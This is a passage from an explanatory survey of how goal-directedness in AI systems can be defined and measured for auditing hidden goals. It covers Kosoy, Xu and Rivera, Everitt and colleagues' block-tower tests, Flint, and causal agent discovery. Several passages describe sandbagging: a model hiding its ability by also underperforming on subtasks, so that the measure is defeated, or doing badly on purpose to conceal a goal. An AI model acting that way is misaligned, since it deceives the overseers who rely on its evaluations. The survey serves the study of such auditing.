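The length of a description depends on the language, but according to *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, changing the language shifts the score by at most a constant. (Kosoy shows this for a close variant of the formula, which replaces the bits earned with the length of the shortest policy that does as well.) The constant doesn't matter when the score is enormous, but it could easily determine the result for a low score like the maze robot's 12 bits. Kosoy accepts that there is no natural way to assign a utility function to something at the low end, such as a rock, and expects goals to become well defined only as the score becomes large.

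A more surprising problem is that powerful optimisers can have short programs. Suppose a general search procedure takes 500 bits to write down, the objective takes 200, and the number of steps to search takes 20. The policy's program is then 720 bits long, so a random draw will produce it with a probability of around 2^−720 or more. This limits the policy to about 720 bits for this objective, and subtracting the objective's own 200 bits leaves a score of at most 520, however good its results are. Letting it search a thousand times longer might make it far more powerful, but would raise the limit by only about ten bits. The formula doesn't account for how long a program runs, and a weak search and a strong one may differ almost entirely in running time. Kosoy presents the formula as tentative and expects to replace its measure of length with one that takes computing resources into account.

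It is also impossible to compute the score exactly, because no algorithm finds the shortest program for every object and the maximum is taken over all computable utility functions. An auditor could still compare a few candidate objectives, using a fixed programming language and a sample of other policies, but would have to choose the candidates.

### The deceived button-presser

A commenter on *Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization* raised the case of Alice as a problem for Kosoy's approach. Alice loves paintings and regularly presses a button without knowing that it destroys them. If one calculates expected utility from what the button really does, the criterion assigns her the opposite of her actual goal. She gets many bits for "destroy paintings", because hardly any policy destroys more paintings than pressing regularly, and none for "create paintings", because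 every other policy does at least as well.

The formula avoids this if M represents Alice's beliefs rather than the facts, because the proofs she has seen make pressing the button look like an excellent way to get more paintings. But if the beliefs can vary, the same behaviour could also mean that Alice hates paintings and believes the button destroys them.

Alice's policy also covers what she would do in other circumstances, which helps distinguish some of these explanations. If people had given her equally good proofs that the button destroys paintings, a painting-lover would have stopped pressing it, and a painting-hater who trusted the proofs would have started. But a painting-hater who takes every proof as evidence for the opposite conclusion would act exactly like the painting-lover in all circumstances. The only thing that counts against this explanation is that such perverse beliefs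 take longer to describe.

More ordinary combinations of beliefs and values can be just as hard to separate. Suppose pressing the button adds one painting if the promise is true and destroys one if it is false. If Alice is 90% sure of the promise and cares equally about gains and losses, she weighs 0.9 against 0.1. If she is only 50% sure but cares nine times as much about a gain as about a loss, she weighs 4.5 against 0.5. The ratio is 9 to 1 in both cases, and the two ratios stay equal if both versions of Alice update their beliefs on the same new evidence. Expected utility multiplies probabilities by values, so we can infer only the product from her choices. Kosoy makes the same point in a note and suggests trying to recover the product instead of the separate probabilities and values.

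Even knowing an agent's beliefs may not be enough to identify its utility function. Kosoy conjectured that if a perfect agent is optimal for two utility functions under the same beliefs, those functions must be equivalent in a certain local sense. According to a later correction, the conjecture is false as stated, though other versions might be true.

To infer a goal from behaviour, an auditor also needs to judge what the system believes. A coding model that deletes a customer's records may have aimed to destroy them, or may have mistaken them for temporary files.

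### Near-optimal for many sparse reward functions

Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, propose a related definition that a computer can estimate. They draw objectives at random and measure how often the policy would be optimal or nearly optimal, rather than searching for the objective that fits the policy best. An objective constructed to fit the policy has little effect on the result, because a random draw is very unlikely to produce it.

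Their setting is a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, the actions available in each, and a rule that gives the next state. A reward function attaches a number to each step from one state to another, and a policy picks an action for each state. Xu and Rivera generate policies by three methods:

- **Random actions.** Pick an action at random in every state.
- **Dense rewards.** Give every step a random reward between −1 and 1, then find an optimal policy for those rewards.
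- **Sparse rewards.** Give random rewards to only some of the steps and almost nothing to the rest, then find an optimal policy.

The goal-directedness of a policy is the ratio of its probabilities under two of these methods, for example

G(π) = P(π | dense rewards) / P(π | random actions)

With 10 states and 4 actions there are 4¹⁰, or about a million, possible policies. If π is optimal for one random reward function in 10,000, and no other policy is optimal for those functions, G is about 105. If π is optimal for only one in ten million, G is about 0.1. A value of 1 means the policy is no more typical of reward-seeking than of random action.

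Sparse rewards are a proxy for simplicity, since a reward function with few entries is quicker to state. They should also favour policies that look far ahead, because the nearest reward may be many steps away. Xu and Rivera therefore also use the ratio of sparse to dense rewards to measure how sparse a policy's likely objective is, given that it has one.

Computing these probabilities directly would mean going through every reward function. Xu and Rivera instead take equal numbers of policies from two methods and train a classifier to tell which method produced each one. If the classifier gives a probability *c* that a policy came from the reward-based method, then by Bayes' theorem G = c/(1 − c). A probability of 0.9 gives a score of 9.

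### What the classifiers picked up

The first tests used 10,000 randomly generated environments with 10 states and 4 actions, in which the system could always choose to stay where it was. The most informative feature of a policy was how often it stayed put, followed by how many other states it could reach from the states it visited. Policies that the classifier rated as more goal-directed stayed put less and kept more options open. This agrees with earlier theoretical work, which found that optimal policies tend to keep options open. But the classifiers could not reliably tell sparse from dense rewards in these environments.

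The result also depended on how the environments were built. In environments where each action led to random states with random probabilities, Xu and Rivera drew 10,000 reward functions and found that the most common optimal policy came up only one to three times. Almost all policies were about equally likely to be optimal, so optimality hardly distinguished a policy from random action. A policy's score therefore depends partly on its environment.

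The next environment was Taxi, a standard game with 500 states and 6 actions in which a taxi collects and delivers a passenger. Xu and Rivera trained 50 policies on dense rewards and 50 on sparse ones, with rewards in only 1% of the states. Their classifiers separated the two groups well. To test whether the classifiers had learned to recognise goal-directedness, Xu and Rivera took policies trained on the real game and changed 70 to 80 of the actions so that the taxi got stuck in loops. The ratings stayed roughly the same. Swapping the actions in pairs, so that the taxi drove north instead of south and east instead of west, didn't change the ratings either. The classifiers seem to have tracked something like how often the taxi stayed in place, and Xu and Rivera describe the Taxi results as inconclusive.

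For language models they had to loosen the definition further. They trained versions of Meta's LLaMA-2-7B on school mathematics problems. Dense versions received a training signal from every token (a word or piece of a word) in each text, while sparse versions received a signal from only one randomly chosen token. A classifier trained on the models' activations also worked on models trained with a different set of problems. It rated models that received signals from one token as the most sparse, followed by those with ten tokens and then those with all tokens.

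This is a neat result, but it is far from measuring goals. A model that learned from one token per text does not necessarily have a simple, far-sighted objective. The classifier recovered a fact about how the models were trained, which an auditor could ask the developer about. Xu and Rivera recognise that anyone who assumes a certain kind of training produces goal-directed models is assuming what the measurement was supposed to find out. They also warn that the classifier may have picked up quirks of their training method.

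Even with perfect classifiers, the ratio would indicate only whether a policy is goal-directed and how strongly. It would not identify which reward function the system pursues, because it adds up the evidence over all of them.

### Performance relative to ability

As with the language model in the larger mazes, a low score can reflect weak pursuit of the goal or a lack of ability. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, try to separate them. They object that earlier measures, among them maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG) from *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024), take too little account of differences in ability. Their own definition of goal-directedness is a model's propensity to use its resources and abilities to achieve a given goal:

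GD = (E[R achieved] − E[R random]) / (E[R attainable] − E[R random])

R is the score on the task. "Random" means a policy that acts at random, and "attainable" means the best policy with the model's own level of ability. The tester names the objective in advance, so nobody can choose one afterwards to fit the behaviour.

Suppose the task is to build the highest possible tower from two blocks. Random choices give 15 cm on average, the model achieves 17.1 cm, and full use of its abilities would give 18 cm. Its score is (17.1 − 15)/(18 − 15) = 0.7. A model that was worse at measuring blocks, and so could average at most 17.1 cm, would score 1 for the same towers.

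The hard part is finding out what is attainable. Everitt and colleagues split each task into subtasks, test the model on those separately, and calculate how well it would do on the full task if it performed each subtask equally well there. In the tower task, each block is between 5 and 10 cm high. The model can measure a block as often as it likes, but each reading has a random error with a standard deviation of 10% of the height. In the subtask, the model estimates the height of one block, and the experimenters record its errors. They then simulate the tower task 10,000 times. In each simulation they add errors from the subtask to the true heights, pick the two blocks that seem tallest, and record the tower's true height. The attainable score is the average of these true heights.

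There were four main tasks in this simulated world of blocks:

1. *Information gathering* is the two-block tower just described.
2. In *cognitive effort*, the model knows the heights and has to divide the blocks between two towers so that the lower one is as high as possible.
3. *Plan and execute* adds the work of building those towers step by step. One action in five goes wrong at random, and one status message in five comes with an irrelevant passage from Wikipedia.
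4. The *combined* task withholds the heights as well, so the model has to measure, plan and build.

Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025. The models ranged from GPT-3.5 Turbo to Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They ran each task and subtask 30 times with each number of blocks (three, four and five). They left out "thinking" models, which reason at length before they answer, because these often made up the environment's replies.

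### What the block tasks showed

Most of the models did not make full use of their abilities, even with five or fewer blocks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest. The most common failing was measuring too little. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably measure again, and continued without doing so.

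The goal-directedness scores differed from plain performance. No model did the plan-and-execute task perfectly, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash still scored very high because they did about as well as their abilities allowed. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o were almost perfect at building a specified arrangement when that was all they had to do, but no better than the others at the full task, which lowered their scores.

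A rival explanation is that models do worse in long conversations. To check this, Everitt and colleagues gave the Gemini models the subtasks one after another in a single conversation. The models generally did better than when they had to organise the whole task themselves, although Gemini 1.5 Flash was a partial exception, so length cannot be the full explanation.

The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks. That order also largely matched two simpler measures of persistence: how high a tower a model rebuilt after an earlier one had collapsed, and how many times it measured a single block. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its towers somewhat, and telling it that its answer didn't matter made them worse, but even the encouraged model fell well short of its estimated ability. These results suggest a fairly stable trait, though they come from one simple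 environment.

*GDM paper*, a forum post about the study (GDM stands for Google DeepMind), gives a different interpretation of the same scores. Gemini 2.0 and Claude 3.7 scored over 95%, and GPT-4 scored over 70%. The test was therefore close to saturation in early 2025, and could not show whether later models are more goal-directed than Claude 3.7. Harder tasks might help, but the method works only when a task splits cleanly into subtasks and results on the subtasks predict the result on the whole task, which is true of few real jobs. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge this restriction, and hope that a model's scores on suitable tasks will be informative about its behaviour on others.

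The forum post also suggests using the measure to detect sandbagging, meaning deliberate underperformance in a test. A sudden low score from a model that normally tries hard would be suspicious. This check would catch a model that holds back only on the full task. If the model also held back on the subtasks, the estimate of its ability would fall along with its performance. In the tower example, the attainable height might be estimated at 17.1 cm instead of 18, and the model would get a perfect score. Everitt and colleagues assume that models need less goal-directedness to do their best on a short subtask than on a long task. That may be true of a model that loses focus, but there is no reason to expect it of one that is hiding its ability.

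### Goals that the tester did not assign

An inner alignment audit looks for a goal that nobody gave the model, whereas Everitt and colleagues measure how fully a model pursues the goal in its instructions. They state that they do not assess other goals, including any the model may have acquired in training, but they note that such goals could affect the score. For example, a model trained to keep its answers short and finish promptly might stop measuring blocks early. Its low score could then be the effect of a second goal rather than a lack of goal-directedness, and an auditor could not tell which from the score alone.

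A high score is no reassurance either, since a model may do its assigned work well for the sake of some distant end.

An auditor who suspects a particular goal could put it into the formula in place of the assigned one. For example, the CoinRun agent collected the coin 3.63 percentage points more often than the baseline agent, whose rate was 55.50%. Suppose that an equally skilled agent pursuing the coin would collect it in 95% of levels, and that the baseline agent replaces random action in the formula. The score for "collect the coin" is then 3.63/(95 − 55.50), or about 0.09, which is strong evidence against the coin being the goal.

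That calculation relies on a guess about what the agent could have done. To find this out for a language model, the auditor would have to ask it to do tasks that form part of the suspected goal, and a model that was concealing the goal would have a reason to do them badly.

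## Definitions that ask what happens when the surroundings change

A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle as long as nobody disturbs it. Someone who wanted the water to stay in would also tighten a loose cap, replace a cracked one and refill the bottle after a spill. Two definitions use this difference as a criterion. Alex Flint, an AI alignment researcher, asks whether a system returns to the same kind of end state after a disturbance. Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, ask whether a system would act differently if its actions had different effects.

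### Flint's optimising system

In *The ground of optimization*, Flint defines an optimising system as one that tends to move from any of a wide range of states into a much smaller set of states, and continues to do so when something disturbs it on the way. The smaller set is the target set, and the wide range is the basin of attraction. Let f_t(x) be the state the system reaches after time t if it starts from x. A target set T and a basin B then have to meet roughly these conditions:

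1. T is a small part of B.
2. From any x in B, f_t(x) tends to end up in T.
3. A disturbance that moves the system to some other state usually leaves it inside B.

Condition 3 expresses robustness, which is always relative to a particular kind of disturbance. A gradient descent program, for example, is robust to changes in the parameters θ but not to changes in its own instructions. If someone overwrites θ halfway through a run, the program will probably still reach a low error, because it recalculates the slopes from the new values. If they flip the minus sign in the update rule instead, the error will rise.

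One optimising system is stronger than another if it recovers from more disturbances or has a smaller target set, but strength is hard to express as a single number. In the Game of Life, a glider gun is a pattern that keeps sending out small moving patterns called gliders. One could flip a single cell, run the board for 1,000 generations, count the gliders, and repeat this for every cell. The share of flips that leave the count unchanged would measure robustness to single flips, but not to two flips at once. Disturbances to physical systems have no common unit, since there is no obvious way to compare a change in a particle's position with a change in its speed.

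A ball in a valley meets the definition. Its basin is the surrounding slopes, its target is the lowest point, and it rolls back if someone pushes it. A room with a heater and a thermostat also qualifies, because the temperature recovers after someone opens a window.

The bottle cap does not meet the definition. If someone moves a drop of water from the bottle to the table, the cap will not put it back. The bottle stays full only if it starts full, so the basin is hardly wider than the target.

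A Go player, an opponent and a board form an optimising system if the player tends to win from many different positions. If someone secretly removes a few stones, a good player adjusts to the new position and still tends to win. The Go master who stands behind the player, ready to step in, makes the system more robust. The master's presence doesn't count against the player, because the definition doesn't compare what happens with what would happen if the player were absent.

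An auditor could apply the same test to the CoinRun agent without looking at its weights. They would start the character in many places, move the coin around, and check which outcomes still occur. On ordinary levels, the character still ends up at the right-hand end but often without the coin, so being at the right-hand end is a much better candidate for the target set than having the coin.

### The superintelligent bottle cap

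Stuart Armstrong, another alignment researcher, contrasted the ordinary cap with a superintelligent one that is dedicated to staying on its bottle and has manufacturing arms to help it. The superintelligent cap would stay on wherever the ordinary cap does, and also in many situations where the ordinary cap would come off, including when somebody tries to remove it. Armstrong concluded that a genuine optimiser differs from other systems in the range of circumstances in which it succeeds.

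This puts the two caps on a scale, but someone has to decide how to count circumstances. Another commenter objected that a boulder beats a human at some tasks under most conditions likely to arise. Staying in one place on a hillside for a century would be an example. Weighting circumstances by how often they occur also gives little weight to deliberate interference, which is rare but separates the two caps most clearly.

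Flint's definition excludes the boulder because it requires a system to return to its target after being moved away from it. A boulder dragged ten metres away stays there, whereas the superintelligent cap would return to the bottle. But a ball in a valley also rolls back after being moved, so it meets this requirement too.

### Balls, puddles and other simple systems

Flint accepts that a ball rolling downhill is an optimising system, although it has nothing resembling agency. A commenter gave the further example of a little water in an upturned bottle cap. The water evaporates, so the cap ends up dry from a wide range of starting states. Flint had made an exception for mere tendencies towards higher entropy, but it may not apply in a sealed container, where the vapour might condense into a puddle elsewhere with the same entropy as before. The exception also can't cover everything that raises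 entropy, because people and robots do so whenever they work.

False positives of this kind could mislead an auditor. For example, a language model might start repeating one phrase in any long conversation and return to it after an interruption. The phrase would be a target under Flint's definition, although the model may have no more of a goal than the ball has.

One way to exclude the ball is to add a condition about energy. *Agnosiophobia in a virtual agent* (2026), a study of moving, self-maintaining patterns in a computer world called Lenia, discusses such a proposal by Francis Heylighen. He proposes that a system is goal-directed to the extent that disturbances don't push it out of its basin, but only if it is far from equilibrium, as living things are. This excludes a ball at rest, which is in equilibrium. It also excludes the Lenia patterns, because Lenia has no explicit energy variable,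 even though the patterns meet many of the usual criteria for goal-directedness. An agent in a simulated game would be excluded for the same reason. Counting the energy used by the computer that runs the game wouldn't help, because a computer that simulates a ball in a valley uses energy too.

The study suggests instead grading systems by the shape and complexity of their basins, which would put the ball and the Lenia patterns on one scale. It is not yet known whether such a scale would work, and the evidence so far comes from four kinds of pattern and one type of disturbance.

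*A Matter of Time* (2026) argues that a system can compensate for disturbances and return to a stable condition without being an agent in the full sense. In its account, full agency requires adjusting to what has not happened yet. A thermostat that switches on the heating once the room is cold would fail this condition, while a person who lights a fire because cold weather is forecast would meet it.

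### Finding the part that optimises

Flint's definition applies to the room, the heater and the thermostat together, without singling out one of them as the optimiser. Sometimes this is an advantage. A person may recover from many financial setbacks, and we can apply the definition without deciding whether their liver, which helps keep them alive and able to work, optimises their bank balance. In other cases, there may be no single part that does the optimising. If someone cleared any square mile of the Earth's surface, life would spread back from the surroundings, so the tendency to recover is not located in any particular square mile.

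An auditor can't leave the matter open, though. A chatbot, its user and the company's support staff may together solve a customer's problem despite many kinds of obstacles, but this would not show whether the chatbot contributes a goal of its own.

Flint proposed that another property might help, namely how easily one can redirect a system to a different target. Turning a thermostat's dial brings the room to a new temperature, which suggests that the dial holds the goal. Kenton and colleagues doubt that this is enough to find the part that makes decisions, because changing almost any part of a system changes the outcome somehow. For example, jamming the heater also brings the room to a new temperature.

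Another suggestion is to count a program as goal-directed if adding it to some environment turns that environment into an optimising system with an interesting target. This again compares what happens with and without the program. The definition also needs to restrict which environments are allowed. Otherwise even an empty program would count, because an environment could contain a capable robot that starts up whenever any program is inserted.

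### Agents as systems that would adapt

Kenton and colleagues define an agent as a system that would adopt a different policy if its actions influenced the world differently. A firm that sets prices to maximise profit meets this definition, because it would change them if it knew that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is not an agent, since its size would stay the same if the pipe were wider.

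To make this precise they use causal graphs, in which an arrow from one variable to another means that the first directly affects the second. Their main example is a mouse on the middle of three squares. Its choice D, left or right, affects its position X, which affects whether it gets cheese, U:

D → X → U

The floor is icy, so the mouse reaches its chosen side with probability p = 0.75 and slips to the other side otherwise. The cheese is on the right with probability q = 0.9 and on the left otherwise.

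Each variable also gets a *mechanism variable*, written with a tilde, which represents the rule for how its value depends on its direct causes. D̃ is the mouse's policy, X̃ is how slippery the ice is (p), and Ũ is where the cheese tends to be (q). In ordinary physical systems these rules are usually independent of each other. For instance, the rule that links altitude to temperature is the same in a flat country as in a mountainous one. But an agent's policy can depend on the other rules. A mouse that learns the cheese has moved changes its policy, which adds an arrow from Ũ to D̃, in the opposite direction to the chain from choice to cheese.

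A change in the surroundings tests an agent's reasons for acting only if the agent can take the change into account before settling on a policy. In *Agency from a causal perspective*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues give the example of Mr Jones, who waters his lawn to keep it green. If his lawn had a type of grass that needs less water, he might water it less. But if someone swapped the grass without his noticing, he would carry on as before, so the swap would not test his reasons for watering.

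### How the procedure finds decisions and goals

The procedure of Kenton and colleagues starts by finding all the arrows. For each pair of variables, the experimenter holds everything else fixed, sets one of the pair to different values and watches whether the other responds. They do this for the mechanism variables too. For every arrow from one mechanism W̃ to another mechanism Ṽ, they then make two checks:

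- **Does W matter for its own sake?** They cut W off from everything it affects. If Ṽ still responds to changes in W̃, then W is more than a means to something else.
- **Does V respond because of its consequences?** They cut V off from everything it affects. If Ṽ now stops responding to W̃, the earlier response depended on what V could bring about.

If the arrow passes both checks, V is a decision and W is a utility, meaning something that the decision optimises. Decisions and utilities connected by such arrows belong to the same agent.

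In the mouse experiments, the chance of cheese after choosing right is pq + (1 − p)(1 − q), and the mouse knows about every change.

| Intervention | Cheese if it chooses right | Cheese if it chooses left | The mouse's policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (p = 0.75, q = 0.9) | 70% | 30% | Right |
| Move the cheese: q = 0.1 | 30% | 70% | Changes to left |
| Make the ice reverse most moves: p = 0.25 | 30% | 70% | Changes to left |
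| Give cheese half the time wherever the mouse is, then change p | 50% | 50% | Does not respond |
| Place the mouse at random whatever it chooses, then change q | 50% | 50% | Does not respond |

Moving the cheese changes the mouse's policy, so there is an arrow from Ũ to D̃. The arrow disappears when the mouse's choice has no effect on where it ends up. U affects nothing else in the graph, so there are no effects to cut off, and the arrow passes both checks. Changing the ice also changes the policy, but only while the mouse's position affects whether it gets cheese. The mouse therefore cares about its position only as a means. The procedure labels D a decision and U its utility, and the experimenter doesn't need to know beforehand that the mouse wants cheese.

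### What the procedure takes for granted

Kenton and colleagues prove that the procedure recovers the correct graph, assuming that agents always choose the best policy for the altered situation and never switch between two equally good ones for no reason. They also assume that the experimenter can make any variable depend on its causes in any way, and that the agents can respond to what the experimenter has done. Finally, they restrict how agents relate to one another. If a human and a robot share the same utility, for instance, the procedure mistakes them for a single agent.

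Trained networks may not meet these assumptions. A language model may change its answer only because a notice about the ice changed the wording of its prompt, and the procedure would record an arrow even though the model was just responding to phrasing. A less capable model may have a goal but fail to find the new best policy.

The procedure is also all-or-nothing, because even the slightest response produces an arrow. MacDermott and colleagues propose measuring how quickly and how effectively a system adapts. One measure of effectiveness is the gap between what the system achieves and the best it could have achieved. Suppose the cheese moves to the left, where a mouse that always goes left would get it 70% of the time. A mouse that keeps going right gets it 30% of the time, a gap of 40 percentage points. A mouse that goes left in 80% of trials gets it 62% of the time, a gap of 8 points.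 MacDermott and colleagues also distinguish robustness, which depends on the changes in its environment that a system can handle, from retargetability, which depends on the changes in its objective that it can handle.

Another problem is how much work the procedure takes. In the comments on the forum post that announced *Discovering Agents* under the same title, a co-author guessed that the work grows with the square of the number of variables. That estimate counts only pairs of variables, but the procedure as written may also have to try every combination of values for the other variables. For ten variables with two values each, this means 90 ordered pairs and 256 combinations for each pair. The same discussion includes an admission that no algorithm can yet list all the agents in an environment. On this view, the definition is valuable mainly because the experiment is possible in principle,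 which makes arguments about agents more precise.

The result also depends on which variables the modeller includes. Kenton and colleagues give an example with three variables: the blueprint for a thermometer, the finished thermometer, and whether its readings are correct. With all three in the graph, the blueprint is a decision and correct readings are its utility. If the modeller leaves out the blueprint, the thermometer becomes the decision, because a different temperature scale would have led someone to build a different thermometer. If the modeller leaves out only the readings, the thermometer becomes the utility.

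*Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) generalises the point, arguing that many systems that turn inputs into outputs are adaptive in one reference frame but not in another, so whether they are agents depends on the frame. That seems too pessimistic if the auditor has a definite question. For example, an auditor who wants to know whether a *finished* thermometer can adjust to a new scale can reject a graph that implicitly includes the factory.

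### Retrained networks and frozen networks

Kenton and colleagues consider a heater that someone has altered so that it cools the room. An existing thermostat does not adapt and keeps switching the device on when the room is cold. But if its designers had known about the change, they would probably have built a different thermostat. The thermostat is therefore an agent only when considered together with the process that created it. The same ambiguity about what to include in the system arises for trained networks.

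They say the same of most systems trained by reinforcement learning (RL). Such a system would pursue a different policy only if someone retrained it in the altered world, so the training process counts as an agent but the policy it produces generally doesn't. *Think carefully before calling RL policies agents* recommends calling the trained network a "policy", which is neutral. RL researchers usually call it an "agent", which assumes an answer to the question under investigation.

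A simple formula shows where the two verdicts come from:

action = π(o, c; θ), with θ = Train(world)

Here o is what the model currently observes, c is its context (what it has read or experienced since training), and θ is its weights. A change in the world can affect the model's actions through θ if someone retrains the model. If θ is frozen, the change can affect them only through o and c.

| System | Returns to a target after disturbance | Adapts to changed effects once made | Adapts if its making counts |
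|---|---|---|---|
| Ball in a natural valley | Yes | No | No |
| Bottle cap | No | No | Yes, through its designer |
| Thermostat, with heater and room | Yes | No | Yes, through its designer |
| CoinRun agent | Yes, to the right-hand end | Probably not | Yes, through retraining |
| Chess program with built-in rules | Yes, to a win | No | Yes, through its programmer |
| Human Go player | Yes, to a win | Yes | Yes |

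If training counts as part of the system, the bottle cap becomes part of an agent again, much as it was "downstream from an optimiser" on the repaired version of the counterfactual definition. In CoinRun, a few randomly placed coins were enough to change the agent that training produced. The training process therefore adapts to where the coin is, and the coin is its utility. That answer is correct, but it gives an auditor only the training objective, which the developer could have told them, and nothing about the agent that ran past the coin.

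Including training is more useful for discovering what a training set-up encourages by accident. Kenton and colleagues discuss a recommender system that is rewarded for the clicks that a model of the user predicts, instead of for actual clicks. Its designers use this reward to try to remove any incentive to shift users' opinions. But if they build the user model from data on past users, a change in how people's opinions respond to recommendations will change the predicted clicks, and so the policy that training produces. In that sense the system still influences opinions in a goal-directed way. An auditor could learn this before deployment, but the finding would be about the set-up rather than one particular network.

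An inner alignment audit examines a network with its weights fixed. If "policy" means the complete rule that maps every possible input to an action, then fixing the weights also fixes the policy. Every network would then trivially fail a test that requires its policy to change, however flexibly it behaves.

Three networks with frozen weights in the mouse's world show why that would be a mistake. The first has learned always to go left. The second looks for the cheese and goes towards it, wherever it is. The third is a language model that reads that the ice now reverses most moves, works out the consequences and chooses the opposite direction. Only the first seems unable to adapt at all, and the third seems to adapt in the way the definition requires. To capture this, we can treat what the model does in a given context as its policy. The model then adopts a new policy whenever a change in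 c leads it to act differently on the same observations.

On this reading, a language model can meet the definition without any lasting change to itself. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) warns that people use "adaptation" both for training and for a fixed model's response to its prompt, and that changes in a model's outputs are not evidence that it has persistently modified itself. For an audit, whether the new behaviour serves the same outcome as the old matters more than whether the change lasts.

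In the discussion of the forum post, a co-author of the causal definition suggests setting apart "proper agents", which are agentic in themselves instead of inheriting their agency from whatever made them. Humans qualify because they can adapt to a new environment without evolving again. Spinal reflexes don't, and ants probably don't either. This category is close to, but not the same as, the optimisers an auditor is looking for. A chess program that searches for winning moves is an optimiser, but if someone changed how the knight moves, it would go on planning with the old rules written into its code. A network might likewise search for ways to reach a goal using a fixed and outdated picture of the world, so a system that fails to adapt may still be an optimiser.

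### Testing a network with its weights frozen

This leads to a test for a finished model, which the auditor runs without updating the weights. The auditor picks an outcome that the model may be pursuing and notes how the model usually reaches it. They then change what an action does, so that the usual route no longer leads to the outcome but another route does. They tell the model about the change, or let it find out by trying, and watch whether it takes the new route.

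Changing the effects of actions is a stricter test than moving the goal. A network that walks towards visible cheese would still head for the cheese if it moved, but might keep pressing the same buttons if left and right were swapped. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) requires systems to adapt to changes in what their actions do in order to have what it calls functional agency. Thermostats don't meet this requirement, but advanced robotic grippers that compensate when a finger becomes less responsive partly do.

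Researchers have already built environments that would suit the test, mostly for other purposes. FrozenLake is a game in which a character crosses a frozen lake to reach a goal. *Connect the Dots* (2026), which trains language models to use what they learn from one task on later ones, includes a version of this game with actions named only "Direction 1" to "Direction 4". The instructions say that the actions move the character up, down, left or right, but not which action does which. The model can't rely on a habit such as "press right", so it has to learn what each action does as it plays.

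An auditor can also look at what an agent does when an action fails. *MIRAGE-Bench* (2025) gives an agent 2 points if its reasoning recognises that its last action had no effect and it adjusts, 1 point if it responds suitably without mentioning the failure, and 0 if it carries on as though the action had worked. The difference between 1 and 2 matters less for a test of goals, where a change of route counts equally whether or not the agent mentions the failure. The scale is also more lenient than such a test, since it accepts deliberately trying the same action again.

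A model may fail to reroute for several reasons. It may lack the ability, as Arghal and colleagues found in their larger mazes. To check this, the auditor can explicitly instruct the model to reach the outcome in the altered world. If it then finds the new route, inability doesn't explain the earlier failure. The model may also have outdated information. In a case study in *GLOVE* (2026), a language model plays FrozenLake with records of its past moves in its prompt. Just after the game changes, those records still describe the old version, and the model needs updated ones to correct its picture of the lake.

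The software around a model can also do some of the adapting. Sun, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Actions Should EARN Their Credit*, describe a method that improves a language model's play over repeated attempts without changing its parameters. The software gives credit to actions that led to higher scores and uses that credit to adjust the probabilities of the actions the model proposes. In the last attempts, it replays stored actions without querying the model if the situation matches the record and the actions are still available. The method did best, or tied for best, in 31 of 33 combinations of task and budget. If an action looked the same but had a new effect, the replay could continue even if the model would have detected the change. Auditors therefore have to decide whether they are testing the model or the whole product.

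In these games the prompt usually states the goal, so successful rerouting shows only that the model pursues an assigned goal flexibly. To look for a goal of the model's own, the auditor has to leave the suspected outcome out of the instructions. Suppose the auditor suspects that a model tries to preserve its work log. They could offer two commands that both complete the assigned job, where A also archives the log and B deletes it. If the model picks A in 90 of 100 runs, it may be choosing A to keep the log or out of habit. The auditor then swaps the commands' effects on the log and tells the model. A shift to B would suggest that the log affects the choice, while continued use of A would suggest a habit.

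Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, propose a complementary test that guarantees the outcome instead of blocking the route. Roughly, an agent intends to cause an outcome with an action if some other action would be just as good for it, were that other action also guaranteed to cause the outcome. Suppose a man burns down his garage for the insurance money, knowing that the fire will also destroy his neighbour's car. He would no longer want to start the fire if he got the money anyway, so he intended to get the money. He would still start it if the car were going to be destroyed anyway, so he did not intend to destroy the car. In the same way, if the model learns that the log will be archived whichever command it uses, its preference for A should disappear, and any preference that remains must have another source.

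An agent's reasons are harder to identify when it has several. Ward and colleagues describe Alice, who donates to charity to help people, to look good to her friends and to get a tax deduction, and would not donate for any one of these alone. If each benefit is worth 4 to her and the donation costs 5, donating is worth 12 − 5 = 7. If she gets the tax deduction without donating, keeping her money is worth 4, so she still donates. If she gets two of the benefits without donating, keeping her money is worth 8, so she stops. Testing one outcome at a time would therefore miss all three of her reasons. The definition instead uses the smallest sets of outcomes that would make the alternative just as good if they happened anyway, but an auditor may have to try many combinations to find them.

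The auditor should also choose changes under which different goals call for different actions. In another example from Ward and colleagues, a recommender earns a reward whenever a user watches. Half the users like comedy and half like drama, and the recommender knows which each user likes. Users will watch either the genre they like or addictive content, so matching tastes and showing addictive content both score 100%. Suppose the recommender then learns that users no longer fall for addictive content, so showing it would score zero while matching tastes would still score 100%. A recommender that had been showing addictive content to increase viewing time should switch to matching tastes. One that had already been matching tastes would continue whether it cared about viewing time or about giving people what they like, so the auditor couldn't tell from this change which goal it had.

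Ward and colleagues show that their behavioural test agrees with a definition based on the agent's beliefs and utility if the agent is robustly optimal and changes its behaviour only to gain utility. Real models meet neither condition exactly, and a result strictly covers only the changes the auditor has tried, so trying a wider range makes it more informative. MEG results also depend on the test conditions. According to the Causal Incentives Working Group, to which several of these researchers belong, Jon Richens and Tom Everitt proved in 2024 that robust generalisation across shifts in the environment requires a causal model. A network that keeps finding new routes under many different changes should therefore contain some representation of what its actions cause.

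## Definitions that ask whether a goal predicts the behaviour

Several definitions count a system as goal-directed to the extent that someone can predict its behaviour by assuming that it pursues a goal. For example, people who play against a chess program usually predict its next move by asking which move would help it win, and they can do this without knowing anything about its code.

### Dennett's three stances

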